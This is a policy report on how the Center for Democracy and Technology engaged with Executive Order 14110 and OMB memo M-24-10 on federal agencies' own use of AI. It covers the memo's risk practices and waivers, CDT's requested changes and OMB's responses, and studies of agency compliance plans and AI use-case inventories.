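# The Center for Democracy and Technology on Executive Order 14110 and OMB memorandum M-24-10

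## What did the order and the memo require, and who at CDT worked on them?

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, his administration's main directive on artificial intelligence (AI), on October 30, 2023. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that issues binding instructions to federal agencies, published memorandum M-24-10 on March 28, 2024, setting rules for the AI that agencies use in their own work. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a Washington nonprofit that works on civil rights and civil liberties in digital technology, filed comments on the draft memo and later studied what agencies disclosed under it. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and OMB replaced the memo that April.

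### How an order and a memo bind agencies

An executive order is a president's written instruction to executive branch officials. It draws on powers the president already has under the Constitution or a statute, so Congress does not vote on it. An OMB memorandum ranks below an executive order. In it, the director of OMB tells agency heads how to carry out a statute or the president's policy. OMB also reviews their budgets, which gives them a reason to comply. A new president can revoke an order with a signature, and a new OMB director can rescind and replace a memo, while repealing a statute takes an act of Congress.

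M-24-10 was based on both the executive order and legislation. In *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Shalanda Young (2024), then OMB's director, cited the order, the AI in Government Act of 2020 and the Advancing American AI Act of 2022. The 2020 act is the basis for compliance plans, in which each agency explains publicly how it will meet the memo's requirements, with a new plan due every two years until 2036. The 2022 act is the basis for the use case inventories, the lists of AI uses that agencies publish every year.

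The inventories predate Biden's order and go back to section 5 of Executive Order 13960, according to the government's *Executive Order 13960 AI Use Case Inventories Reference*. President Trump signed that order in December 2020, and *A Call to Uphold OMB Guidance on Federal Agency Use Case Inventories* (2025) reminded the second Trump administration of this when asking it to keep the lists at their current level of detail. OMB wrote the risk-management steps at the center of M-24-10, though, and could rewrite them because no statute spelled them out.

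Young also said that the memo governed only agencies' own use of AI and created no rights or obligations for the public. Someone wronged by an agency's software could not rely on the memo as a source of rights in court. OMB and the agencies themselves were responsible for enforcement, and outsiders could only read what the agencies published.

### From the order to the memo

Biden's order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), sets out eight principles, one of which concerns the risks of the government's own use of AI. In section 10, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *OMB Imposes Comprehensive AI Use, Procurement, and Risk Management Requirements*, Biden told the OMB director to issue guidance to agencies on using AI effectively and managing its risks. The order also required companies developing the most powerful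 general-purpose models to report to the government on their training and safety tests.

OMB published a draft memo two days after the signing and took comments until December 5, 2023, according to its response to them, *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). The memo covered independent regulators such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, which Biden's definition of "agency" had left out, because Young used the broader definition in the two statutes.

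Every agency had to appoint a Chief AI Officer, who could be an existing official with enough expertise in AI. The two dozen largest agencies, listed in the Chief Financial Officers Act, also needed an AI governance board under their deputy secretary. The officer had an awkward mix of duties: promoting AI inside the agency, advocating its benefits to the public, managing its risks, and deciding which systems to exempt from the rules.

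| Deadline | What agencies owed |
|---|---|
| May 27, 2024 (60 days) | A Chief AI Officer; at the largest agencies, a governance board |
| September 24, 2024 (180 days) | A public compliance plan, or a statement that the agency neither uses nor expects to use covered AI |
| Before October 15, 2024 | Any request to OMB for an extension |
| December 1, 2024 | The minimum practices in place, or an end to the non-compliant use; a public summary of waivers and exemptions |
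| March 28, 2025 (365 days) | A public AI strategy, at the largest agencies |
| Every year | A use case inventory |

Starting in 2024, the inventories had to identify the uses that affected rights or safety and describe how the agency managed the risks. In its *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024), OMB told agencies to include existing and planned uses, and to mark retired systems as no longer in use instead of deleting them.

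These requirements had large exceptions for national security. The memo did not cover AI that forms part of a national security system, and intelligence agencies did not have to follow the minimum practices for any of their AI. The Department of Defense did have to follow them outside its national security systems, but it reported only aggregate figures rather than listing each use.

### Which systems counted

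Young defined two categories of AI. AI is *rights-impacting* if its output is a principal basis for a decision or action about a specific person or entity, and the decision has a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on civil rights, privacy, equal opportunity, or access to critical government services. AI is *safety-impacting* if it triggers an action itself, or officials rely mainly on it to make a decision, and the result could seriously affect the safety of people, the environment, critical infrastructure, or strategic assets. A system could be both.

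OMB added two lists of 14 purposes each so that agencies would not have to argue every case from scratch. It presumed that AI used for a listed purpose belonged in the matching category. Both lists include medical diagnosis. The safety list also includes moving vehicles autonomously and controlling the safety-critical functions of dams, and the rights list includes tenant screening, hiring decisions and facial recognition in policing.

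The lists used a looser test than the definitions did. A listed use came under the presumption if the AI would "control or significantly influence" the outcome, whereas the definition of rights-impacting AI required the output to be a principal basis for the decision. A Chief AI Officer could exempt a listed use from the minimum practices by determining, after a documented risk assessment of the particular system, that it did not meet the definition. The officer had to make this determination personally and report it to OMB within 30 days.

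### An invented example: a tool that flags fraudulent claims

In a hypothetical example, a federal agency that pays disability benefits buys a tool that scores each new claim from 0 to 100 for likely fraud. The vendor trained the tool on ten years of the agency's past investigations. When a claim scores above 80, the agency holds the payment until an investigator has looked at the claim.

The tool counts as AI because it learned from data. The memo would not have covered software that only follows rules people wrote, such as a check for duplicate bank account numbers. The memo also applies because a federal agency runs the tool. Young encouraged agencies to consider the practices when awarding grants but did not require it, so a state agency could have bought the same product with federal money and had no obligations under M-24-10.

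Detecting fraudulent use of government services is on the list of rights-impacting uses. The Chief AI Officer might reply that an investigator makes the real decision. That argument looks weak for this tool, because the score alone triggers the hold on payment, and a month without income is a material effect. The argument would be stronger if the score only changed the order of the investigators' queue.

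If the presumption stands, the agency must follow nine practices that apply to both safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, and six more if the AI is rights-impacting. It must complete five of the fifteen before using the AI.

In the impact assessment, the agency states the tool's purpose and expected benefit, in numbers where possible (for instance, dollars of improper payments stopped). It records how the tool could fail and whom that would hurt. It also has to document where the data came from and whether they suit the task. A fraud tool can easily go wrong here, because past investigations show whom investigators chose to look at, which is not the same as who committed fraud. If the benefits do not meaningfully outweigh the risks, the agency should not use the tool.

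The agency tests the tool in conditions as close as possible to actual claims processing and gets feedback from the staff who will use it. If the vendor won't share its code, the agency must still test the tool, which it can do by querying it and studying the outputs.

**Independent evaluation.** Someone who had no direct part in developing the system must review the assessment and the test results. The reviewer can work for the same agency, so this requirement is much weaker than an outside audit.

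In **disparity testing**, the agency checks whether the tool uses protected characteristics such as race or age, or stand-ins for them, and whether it performs worse for some groups. For example, the tool might wrongly hold 2 in 100 honest claims from younger applicants and 6 in 100 from older ones. The agency must reduce that gap if it leads to unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. If the agency cannot adequately reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination, it must stop using the tool for decisions.

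Agencies had to consult affected communities and use what they heard. To show the limits of this requirement, Young gave the example of benefits fraud, where an agency need not consult the target of an investigation but should consider when to ask civil society groups or academics about the technology's effects.

The other ten practices apply for as long as the agency uses the tool. Six of them are common to both categories. The agency must monitor the tool for declining performance, have people review its risks and test it again at least once a year, and reduce any new risks that appear. It must train investigators to resist automation bias, the habit of favoring a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence, and decide which actions the tool may never take without a person, probably including denying a claim outright. It must also describe the tool in plain language in its inventory and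 tell claimants that AI is in use, as far as the law and the protection of investigations allow.

The remaining four requirements applied only to rights-impacting AI. The agency had to monitor for discrimination that emerged after launch. It had to notify people of adverse decisions, and Young named "deeming a transaction fraudulent" as one that called for notice, though an agency could delay it during an active investigation. It had to offer human review "where practicable" to anyone who contested the result, and an existing appeals process was enough. Finally, it had to let people opt out in favor of a human, but Young exempted AI used solely to prevent, detect or investigate fraud, so claimants could not opt out of a fraud detection tool.

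### Extensions, waivers and the duty to stop

An agency that could not finish these steps by December 1, 2024 had to stop using the system until it complied, unless it had an extension or a waiver. OMB could grant a nonrenewable extension of up to one year to an agency that justified the delay and set out a plan for complying.

A waiver was easier to get. The agency's own Chief AI Officer could excuse a system from one or more practices by finding, in writing, that compliance would increase risks to rights or safety overall or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations." The agency had to report the waiver to OMB within 30 days but did not need OMB's approval. The memo set no end date for waivers, though the agency had to certify each year that they remained valid. If the vendor of the fraud tool could not supply results by age group, the officer could in principle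 waive that test and keep the tool running. CDT had asked OMB to tighten the waiver process while the memo was still a draft.

### CDT and its AI Governance Lab

CDT was founded in 1994 and had almost 50 staff at the end of 2023. It announced its AI Governance Lab on October 23, 2023, a week before Biden signed the order. CDT's *AI Regulation Heats Up* (2023) described the Lab's job as engaging directly with AI companies, supporting public interest advocates and guiding policymakers on standards.

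Miranda Bogen is the founding director of CDT's AI lab, and Kevin Bankston joined as senior advisor. Both had worked on AI policy at Meta. Before that, Bogen was an analyst at the nonprofit Upturn, and Bankston spent almost a decade at the Electronic Frontier Foundation. Bogen told the privacy professionals' association IAPP that people can agree on high-level concepts in theory, but implementation determines whether rules hold AI developers accountable (*How the leaders of CDT's new AI lab want to shape the policy conversation*). CDT also lists research fellow Gabriel Nicholas and senior technologist Hannah Quay-de la Vallee on the leadership team. The advisory committee consisted of Deb Raji, Dave Willner, Rumman Chowdhury and Irene Solaiman, all serving in a personal capacity.

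The Lab published its first major report, the 120-page *Navigating Demographic Measurement for Fairness and Equity*, in May 2024. CDT (2024) presented it as a response to governments' growing expectation that organizations look for bias in their AI systems. The subject is directly relevant to M-24-10, because an agency can hardly compare error rates across groups without some way of knowing who belongs to each group.

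The Lab's leaders also took part in the debate over what "AI safety" should mean. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had set up an AI Safety Institute Consortium of companies, academics and civil society groups, which it tied to the tasks in Biden's order. CDT's *2023 Annual Report* (2024) credits CDT as a whole, not the Lab, with helping to start the consortium. On March 18, 2024, CDT joined the American Civil Liberties Union and others in the *Civil Society Letter to Secretary Raimondo* (2024), which asked NIST to keep a view of safety that covers the full range of algorithmic harms. Bankston had made a similar point to IAPP when the Lab opened. The federal government's National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) cited a statement by Bogen in its *Findings Recommendations AI Safety* (2024), which treats AI as part of a larger system with both technical and social sides.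 NIST has since dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name and added investment and economically beneficial adoption to its aims.

Staff elsewhere in CDT did most of the identifiable work on agencies' own use of AI. Quinn Anex-Ries, a senior policy analyst on the Equity in Civic Technology team, wrote *Best Practices for Public Sector AI Use Case Inventories* (2024). CDT (2026) also credits Anex-Ries with a review of federal AI use a year after OMB's new guidance. CDT submitted its December 2023 response to the draft memo, *Comments on OMB 2023 0020 Draft Guidance for Agency Use of AI* (2023), in the organization's name. Its footnotes cite earlier work by Dan Bateyko on federal grants for AI, by Elizabeth Laird and Maddy Dwyer on schools, and by Quay-de la Vallee on public agencies' use of biometrics to fight fraud.

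Quay-de la Vallee's place on the Lab's leadership team shows that the two groups overlapped. Lab staff may also have helped write the comments, which describe CDT's mission in almost the same words that the annual report uses for the Lab, but shared boilerplate is weak evidence of authorship. CDT's chief executive, Alexandra Reeve Givens, wrote in the annual report that everyone at CDT works on AI.

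## What did CDT ask OMB to change, and what did the final memo adopt?

CDT filed its comments on December 5, 2023, the last day OMB accepted them. CDT (2023) liked most of the draft. It welcomed OMB's decision to turn several principles from the White House's nonbinding 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights into requirements for agencies, including impact assessments, opt-outs and consultation with affected groups. But it worried that agencies would interpret the rules inconsistently, or find ways around them, unless OMB gave more guidance and checked their decisions.

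### Which AI the memo should cover

The draft covered AI that agencies use themselves and left out AI that they pay others to use. CDT gave the example of public housing, where local housing authorities had bought surveillance cameras, many with facial recognition, using safety grants from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). HUD meant the money for fighting crime, but the authorities also used the cameras to catch tenants breaking their leases and to evict them. HUD later advised that the grants could not pay for this. CDT asked OMB to make each Chief AI Officer responsible for the risks of AI that the agency funds. It also suggested that agency lawyers review grants involving AI before the money is paid.

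CDT wanted OMB to keep every use on the list of presumed rights-impacting and safety-impacting AI, because news reports, court cases and research had documented the harms. It also asked for the list to cover face scans, license plate tracking and DNA tests by Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE investigates civil violations as well as crimes, so the draft's entries on policing and immigration might not cover these uses. CDT cited a report that ICE had used facial recognition on the driver's license photos of one in three American adults. It also wanted the list to name surveillance of public housing tenants and AI that targets union membership or workplace organizing.

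### Recognizing risk and measuring bias

Even a good list works only if officials recognize what is on it. CDT cited a study in which graduate-level computer scientists misjudged whom an AI system might harm, and how. NASA's inspector general found that staff reported AI according to their own understanding of the term. CDT therefore asked for public guidance on classifying systems, an interagency working group and a named contact at OMB. It also suggested that NIST develop an impact assessment standard with risk levels, like the low, moderate and high ratings NIST already uses for information security.

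The draft told agencies to show that AI was "a good fit" for a task when they could not quantify its benefits. CDT wanted them to compare AI with alternatives that don't use it. The agency with the fraud detection tool might find that hiring more investigators would stop as many improper payments. CDT added that people consulted about a system could judge it better if they knew the alternative.

Bias testing was a harder problem because many agencies do not know the race or other characteristics of the people they serve. CDT cited a review of agencies' equity plans in which 21 of 25 agencies named missing demographic data as a barrier. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had also heard that employees avoided looking for bias because they feared litigation. CDT relayed proposals from Stanford researchers to speed up approval of surveys that ask for demographic data, treat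 bias assessments as statistical research under the Privacy Act, and restrict use of the data to measuring and correcting bias.

CDT also asked for advice on when agencies should estimate the missing data. One established method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, estimates a person's race or ethnicity from their surname and address. In simplified form, the calculation is:

P(group | surname, place) ∝ P(group | surname) × P(place | group)

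Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 40% to group B. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 members of A live in a given neighborhood, compared with 4 in 1,000 members of B. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for A and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 for B, so someone with that surname in that neighborhood has about a 73% chance (1.6/2.2) of belonging to B. An agency can use such probabilities to estimate error rates by group without asking anyone's race. CDT warned that the estimates can overstate or understate a gap between groups, though they still help show its direction. For religion or sexual orientation, it thought there might be compelling reasons not to guess at all. An agency with no data should still check the tool's inputs for obvious stand-ins for race and other protected traits.

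Finally, CDT suggested requiring agencies or their vendors to search for a "less discriminatory algorithm," meaning one that is as accurate as the original but treats groups more equally. It cited research by Emily Black and colleagues that found such an alternative almost always exists. The search usually takes little extra work because developers already compare several models. For example, a vendor might have two equally accurate fraud models, one of which wrongly holds half as many honest claims from older applicants, but it would have to compare them on that measure to find out.

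### The case against easy waivers

The draft let Chief AI Officers waive practices that would raise risks or impede critical operations. CDT argued that this gave agencies an incentive to skip the rules. It asked OMB to adopt a strong presumption against waivers and to allow them for whole groups of systems only in extraordinary circumstances.

CDT offered two legal models for limiting waivers. One was the "good cause" exception, which lets agencies skip the usual step of publishing a proposed regulation and taking comments on it. Courts have refused to accept a bare claim of emergency, an agency's own efficiency goals or an approaching statutory deadline as good cause. CDT wanted similar limits on waivers, so that an agency could not justify one by pointing to a delay it had caused itself.

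The other model came from the Federal Communications Commission (FCC). A telecom company can ask the FCC to stop enforcing a rule against it, but the rule must be unnecessary for keeping charges and practices fair and for protecting consumers, and lifting it must be consistent with the public interest.

The FCC comparison is imperfect because a telecom company must ask a separate regulator for a waiver, whereas the memo lets an agency's own officer decide and then tell OMB. CDT sometimes wrote as if agencies would submit waivers to OMB, but it did not explicitly ask OMB to take the decision away from the officers. It did ask OMB to publish a yearly analysis of whether agencies were granting waivers appropriately.

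CDT also objected to the draft's exemption for research and development. It wanted the minimum practices to apply to research on human subjects because such research can affect their welfare.

### What OMB adopted

The table compares CDT's main requests with Young's draft and the final memo.

| CDT's request | Draft, November 2023 | Final memo, March 2024 | Adopted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cover AI funded by grants | Not covered | A footnote encourages agencies to consider the practices | No |
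| Keep every presumed use | 11 entries on each list | 14 entries on each list, but a few uses dropped | Partly |
| Add immigration enforcement | Status decisions, border access, location monitoring | Adds risk assessments related to status and forecasts of migration | Partly |
| Add public housing | "Tenant screening or controls" | Adds monitoring of public housing tenants | Yes |
| Add union activity | Absent | Absent | No |
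| Help agencies classify risk | No detailed guide | A council to share templates and best practices | Partly |
| Compare AI with non-AI options | AI must be "a good fit" | AI must be "better suited" than alternatives, if the agency cannot quantify benefits | Partly |
| Advise on missing demographic data | No advice | No advice | No |
| Search for less discriminatory algorithms | Absent | Absent | No |
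| Presume against waivers | Two broad grounds | Same grounds, with yearly certification and public summaries | Partly |
| Cover research on human subjects | Research and development exempt | Most research outside the memo | No |

OMB fully adopted only one of CDT's requests, adding the monitoring of public housing tenants to the list. This change would not have prevented the case that inspired the request, because local authorities had bought the cameras with grants and the memo's requirements covered only federal agencies' own AI. In its response to comments, OMB explained that grants were outside the memo's scope because the two statutes and Biden's order concerned agencies' own use of AI.

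OMB kept most of the uses presumed to affect safety or rights. It removed responses to insider threats and virtual reality training at work, and narrowed "detecting fraud" to fraud against government services. OMB rejected a formal process for reviewing the lists because the statutes already required periodic updates to the memo, but it moved the lists to an appendix to make them easier to revise. It added nothing about unions to the lists, but elsewhere in the memo it told agencies to consult federal employees affected by AI and suggested outreach to their unions.

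On non-AI options, OMB replied that the draft already told agencies to decide from evidence whether AI suited a task. The final wording is stronger than that reply suggests, because it replaces "a good fit" with "better suited", which requires a comparison. But the comparison applies only where an agency cannot quantify the benefit. For example, an agency that could calculate how much money its fraud tool saved had no explicit duty to ask whether investigators would have saved more.

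OMB thought that changing how agencies apply the privacy and survey laws was outside the memo's scope. Some people had also told OMB they opposed collecting more demographic data, partly because agencies might use it for other purposes. OMB settled on steps agencies could take with data they could readily get. Agencies without such data, the ones CDT was most worried about, still had to test for disparities but got little help.

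The final memo made waivers more transparent but not much stricter. Young deleted a line that let a waiver last as long as the agency used the AI, and barred Chief AI Officers from delegating waiver decisions. The public could read a summary of each waiver and its justification, unless the law or government policy prevented its release. The grounds for granting a waiver stayed the same, and group waivers remained. Young also added "undue hardship on the agency" as a ground for waiving the opt-out.

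### How much of this was CDT's doing?

OMB received 208 submissions, and its response does not name who sent them. One passage describes a proposal to document "the expected benefit of AI relative to non-AI options," which is very close to CDT's wording, so OMB's staff had probably read CDT's comments. But OMB thought the draft already met this request.

In January 2024, CDT and eight other groups, including the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), the Brennan Center for Justice and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), set out their shared requests in CDT's *Priorities for Office of Management & Budget Memorandum on Advancing Governance, Innovation*, which gives page references to each group's own comments. Eight of the nine had asked for tighter rules on waivers, and four had asked OMB to cover federally funded programs. Only CDT and the Center for American Progress had made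 the request on immigration, public housing and unions. CDT is therefore more likely to have influenced the new entry on public housing tenants than most of the other changes, though others among the 208 may have asked for it too.

One of the clearest matches between a request and the final memo involves the research institute Data & Society, which asked OMB to delete "to the extent practicable" from the duty to consult affected groups. The final memo omits the phrase from that duty. CDT's comments had not asked for this change. Other organizations also saw their work in the memo. EPIC's *OMB Finalizes Long-Awaited Guidance on Federal AI Use* (2024) described impact assessments and notice requirements as practices "championed by EPIC," although both were already in the draft. In Public Citizen's *New Guidance for Government AI Use Includes Critical Protections for Civil Rights*, the consumer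 group's Richard Anthony was pleased to see its call for consulting minorities "realized."

The coalition also went beyond CDT's own requests by including EPIC's proposal to ban emotion recognition, social scoring and some facial recognition, and the Brennan Center's proposal for an outside oversight body. OMB declined to ban any use, arguing that agencies could manage the risks case by case and should keep the benefits.

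### Too broad, or too easy to escape?

Stanford RegLab (2023), a law and policy research group, thought the draft generally struck a thoughtful balance between innovation and safeguards. The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA), a trade group, called the draft's categories too broad. OMB reported the same complaint from some commenters, who feared that the definitions would cover innocuous uses. Others said that documenting the training data of very large models was infeasible and could expose trade secrets. One doubted that OMB had the authority to make agencies stop using AI that did not comply with the rules, but OMB defended its authority.

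OMB partly accommodated critics who wanted narrower rules. The draft defined AI as rights-impacting if its output was "a basis" for a decision with significant effects, while the final memo required the output to be "a principal basis." A score that an investigator weighs alongside five other pieces of evidence would meet the draft definition but might not meet the final one. OMB also moved the deadline for the minimum practices from August 1 to December 1, 2024, because many commenters thought agencies needed more time.

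Civil liberties groups thought the final memo gave agencies too many ways to avoid its requirements. The ACLU warned that exceptions for sensitive law enforcement information could undermine the memo, and pointed out that it did not protect people from abuses by state agencies that receive federal money. The Brennan Center (2024) saw "needed safeguards" but objected to agencies' wide discretion to waive them or opt out.

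Both sides could have been right, because broad categories can burden harmless systems while generous waivers exempt dangerous ones. The risk from waivers would depend on how often Chief AI Officers used their discretion to grant them, which nobody could know in March 2024.

### Testing AI before and after buying it

Five of the 24 pages of CDT's December comments were about procurement. Agencies usually try to pick the best vendor through competition before they sign a contract. CDT argued that this works poorly for AI, because an agency cannot fully evaluate a system until it is in use. Contracts typically run for five years, and a model can become less accurate in that time as the people or conditions it is used on change. If the contract does not say who must retrain the model or fix its mistakes, the agency and the vendor may each expect the other to pay.

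CDT suggested that OMB write a template questionnaire for vendors on accuracy, results for marginalized groups, sources of training data, and the handling of complaints. Agencies could already test products before awarding a contract, and CDT wanted them to do so more, with demonstrations in which vendors "show, not tell." It also wanted lawyers to review contracts for AI that affects rights or safety. Agencies would need a budget and a plan for monitoring the AI after buying it. Every expert CDT interviewed for a forthcoming report doubted that agencies were meaningfully planning for this.

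The final memo's provisions on purchasing were only recommendations. Young added advice that agencies require "sufficient post-award monitoring" where appropriate, and kept the draft's advice to check vendors' claims in the setting where the agency would use the product. OMB left further steps to separate guidance, which both Biden's order and the Advancing American AI Act required.

When OMB asked for ideas on that guidance, CDT (2024) replied on April 29, a month after the final memo came out. CDT thanked OMB for its "continued leadership on AI policy" and urged it to go further. Elizabeth Laird and Hannah Quay-de la Vallee of the civic technology team signed the comments with Ridhi Shetty, a policy counsel working on privacy and data.

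These comments were more technical than the December ones. CDT wanted vendors to explain what their tests measured. For example, a vendor that had tested a text generator for privacy might report how often the model completed a passage from its training data after seeing the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words). CDT also wanted vendors to break down results by race, gender and disability, and to share the individual test questions and answers behind their averages, since an average can hide bad questions. It gave the example of a bias test that asked whether a civil servant was "a bureaucrat" or "a bee keeper" at heart, which is unlikely to measure any bias that matters. Ideally, agencies could also try the system on their own examples before signing a contract.

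CDT wanted agencies to do much of the testing themselves, because even good results from a vendor would not show how a system performs in a particular agency. It also proposed hiring independent auditors under a separate contract. To help smaller companies compete, it advised against specifying a model's size when a smaller one could do the job, and against automatically choosing the lowest qualified bid.

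OMB issued the purchasing guidance in *M-24-18* (2024), dated September 24. It told agencies to consider AI's risks when they plan a purchase, the stage at which CDT had argued that better contracts must begin. The White House's *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024) lists the memo's aims as managing risk and performance, promoting competition, and setting up structures to govern purchases. CDT shared these aims, but they are too general to trace to its proposals. OMB had already recommended competition among AI vendors in the November 2023 draft, before CDT filed either set of comments.

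## Did agencies comply, and what did CDT's monitoring show?

By January 2025, all the largest agencies had published compliance plans, and agencies together had disclosed more than 2,000 uses of AI. They were much further behind on the safeguards. As of December 2024, agencies had labeled 227 uses as affecting rights or safety, and OMB gave them up to an extra year to finish the minimum practices for 206 of these. CDT studied the inventories of AI uses, while EPIC and Stanford researchers reviewed the compliance plans in detail.

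### The inventories before M-24-10

CDT reviewed agencies' AI inventories in the summer of 2023, before Biden signed his order. Bowman Cooper published the results that July in *Like Looking for a Needle in an AI-Stack*, and CDT used them in its December comments to OMB. Some agencies described a system in one line and others in a full paragraph. Many summaries were too vague to show what a tool was for or whom it might affect. Most entries had no date, so it was hard to tell when they were last updated. Agencies also posted their lists in different places and formats, although the Chief Information Officers Council, a group of agencies' technology heads, had tried to standardize them. CDT did not say in its comments how many entries had each fault.

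CDT's figures came from a Stanford study of 220 agencies, *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), by Christie Lawrence and colleagues. About three in four agencies that might have had to publish an AI inventory had not done so. Some may have had no AI to list, but nearly half of the 49 agencies publicly known to use AI had not published an inventory either. The Department of Housing and Urban Development, the Small Business Administration and the Postal Service all failed to publish known uses.

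A week after CDT filed its comments, the Government Accountability Office (GAO) reported similar problems with the content of agencies' inventories. It found incomplete or inaccurate data in 15 of the 20 inventories it checked. Two agencies had listed systems they later decided were not AI.

### What CDT wanted in an inventory

CDT thought readers should be able to learn from a short summary what a system does, and why, when and how the agency uses it. It gave examples of entries that failed this test, including one from the National Institutes of Health that described a system only as "Protection of Windows and Mac endpoints from Cyberthreats." That description gives the goal but not what the AI does. The table lists the information CDT wanted in each summary, with invented answers for a similar tool.

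| CDT's proposed field | Invented answer |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Records of the programs running on each staff computer |
| What the AI predicts or decides | Whether a program is likely to be malicious |
| The agency's goal | To stop attacks before they spread |
| Measure of success | Share of test attacks caught; false alarms per week |
| When the agency uses it | Continuously, before an analyst reviews the alert |
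| Planned length of use | Three years, until the contract ends |
| Who uses it | The central security team |

In one of its entries, the Department of Agriculture named several statistical techniques, including random forests and neural networks, without explaining what it was trying to predict.

CDT also wanted agencies to be required to report where their training data came from and which AI techniques they used, which was optional at the time. It suggested that OMB supply sample wording, require dates, discourage jargon and reject one- or two-sentence summaries when a use needed more explanation. Some of these checks could be automated, for example with a form that officials cannot submit if a required field is blank.

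The government already combined agencies' inventories on its AI website, but CDT found no rule requiring it to. CDT asked OMB to make the central inventory mandatory, keep an archive of old versions, and name the agencies that had not submitted anything. It also wanted the data in a form that software could retrieve automatically.

In each entry, the agency would also state whether the system affected rights or safety, and why, and explain any waiver of the risk rules. It would link to the system's impact assessment, which would include the number of items in each training dataset and the results for different demographic groups. A claimant could then have looked up whether the agency had compared the fraud detection tool's wrongful holds by age, and what it had found.

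CDT wanted a classified annex for uses that agencies could not disclose. The congressional intelligence committees, GAO and the National Security Council would have access to it, and independent overseers such as the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board would help review it. CDT also asked OMB to define when disclosure was not "practicable," so that police and immigration agencies could not overuse that exception.

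Finally, CDT proposed a public scorecard that would grade agencies on responsible AI. The Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act (FITARA) scorecard already graded them on how they managed technology, and CDT credited it with much of their improvement in adopting and inventorying IT. A similar scorecard for AI would have given agency heads a reason to care about the minimum practices before something went wrong.

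OMB adopted some of these ideas, though other groups had also asked for better inventories. The 2024 inventory identified uses that affected rights or safety and showed which had extensions or waivers. OMB published the combined lists as a machine-readable file in a public GitHub repository. Its *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* told agencies to include systems that contractors had developed for them and AI built into other products. But M-24-10 did not require agencies to publish their full impact assessments, and OMB did not create the classified annex or the scorecard.

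### Did agencies publish compliance plans?

The September 24, 2024 deadline for compliance plans was the first broad test of M-24-10. The headline figures from two studies of the results look very different.

Tobin-Miyaji (2024), in *Federal Agencies Largely Miss the Mark on Documenting AI Compliance Plans*, wrote for EPIC that only about half of agencies had complied, but a footnote gives the count as 31 plans from 50 agencies, or 62%. Late plans could explain the difference. The 31 include plans from 23 of the 24 largest agencies, and Stanford counted only 19 of those agencies as meeting the deadline. If so, at least four of the 31 plans were late, and at most 27 of the 50 agencies, or 54%, were on time.

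Wang, Suzgun and colleagues (2025) took a wider scope in the Stanford study, *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates*. They searched public sources on 266 agencies up to October 20, 2024, and interviewed several Chief AI Officers anonymously. They found 42 plans and 13 statements that an agency had no covered AI. The result depends heavily on which agencies one counts.

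| Study | Agencies counted | Published a plan or statement | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tobin-Miyaji | 50 agencies | 31 (plans only) | 62% |
| Wang and colleagues | The 24 largest | 24, five of them late | 100% |
| Wang and colleagues | Those 24 plus 11 large independent agencies | 30 | 86% |
| Wang and colleagues | 86, with bureaus grouped under their departments | 55 | 64% |
| Wang and colleagues | All 266, with bureaus counted separately | 55 | 21% |

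The 21% figure is misleading because many bureaus relied on their department's plan, and OMB had not said whether each needed its own. The 86% figure better reflects how large agencies responded. That rate was much higher than under an earlier order from Trump's first term, for which only 5 of 40 agencies had published the required AI plans.

### What the plans contained

Wang and colleagues scored the plans on 18 criteria. OMB's template for the plans was not public, so they reconstructed it from passages that several agencies had copied. Of the 42 agencies with plans, 37 mentioned an internal AI governance body and 31 described how they collected AI uses for the inventory. Only 15 described a procedure for identifying uses they could leave out of it. The Treasury Department complained that federal definitions of AI kept changing. CDT had warned of a similar problem when it asked OMB for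 help with classification.

Agencies commonly struggled with funding and staffing. The Commerce Department called AI governance "broadly unfunded." About two-thirds of agencies had not specifically requested money for AI in their 2025 budgets. Of the 80 publicly named Chief AI Officers, 71 also held another job, such as chief information officer. Some officers told the researchers that this made sense at a small agency, while officers at larger ones saw advantages in a full-time role. An officer with two jobs has less time to check whether a system needs a waiver or has passed its tests.

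These scores measure what agencies wrote about, which is weaker evidence of compliance than what they did. Tobin-Miyaji looked more closely at the quality of the plans and thought many simply repeated the memo. OMB had asked agencies to describe barriers to responsible AI, and the Securities and Exchange Commission replied that it would set up a working group to identify them. The Energy Department wrote that a working group would help put the minimum practices in place but didn't explain how.

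Tobin-Miyaji also criticized agencies for leaving specific systems out of their plans. The Social Security Administration uses a tool called Insight to flag possible problems in disability decisions. Its analysts use these flags when recommending whether to uphold or reverse a decision. The agency's inspector general had found that 20% of surveyed staff who used Insight reported problems with its accuracy. Tobin-Miyaji argued that Insight affected rights and that the agency's plan should have made this clear.

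The criticism is partly unfair, because M-24-10 required agencies to list their systems in the inventory, not in the compliance plan, and the new inventories were not due until December. The agency might also argue that an analyst who checks each flag does not use it as a principal basis for a decision. But the case shows why CDT wanted agencies to publish their reasons for classifying a system. Without those reasons, an outsider cannot tell whether an agency considered the question and disagreed or never considered it.

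### Counting the uses in 2024

OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2024) listed 1,757 uses from 37 agencies as of December 17, 2024, including 227 that affected rights or safety. By January 23, 2025, OMB's *2024 Federal AI Use Case Inventory* (2025) listed 2,133 uses from 41 agencies, including 351 that affected rights or safety.

The total rose because OMB kept adding submissions after the deadline. The December list had no entries from the Departments of Justice, Transportation or Education. About a third of the net increase were uses affecting rights or safety, compared with 13% of the original list. People who relied on the December figures would therefore have underestimated how much of the government's AI fell under the minimum practices.

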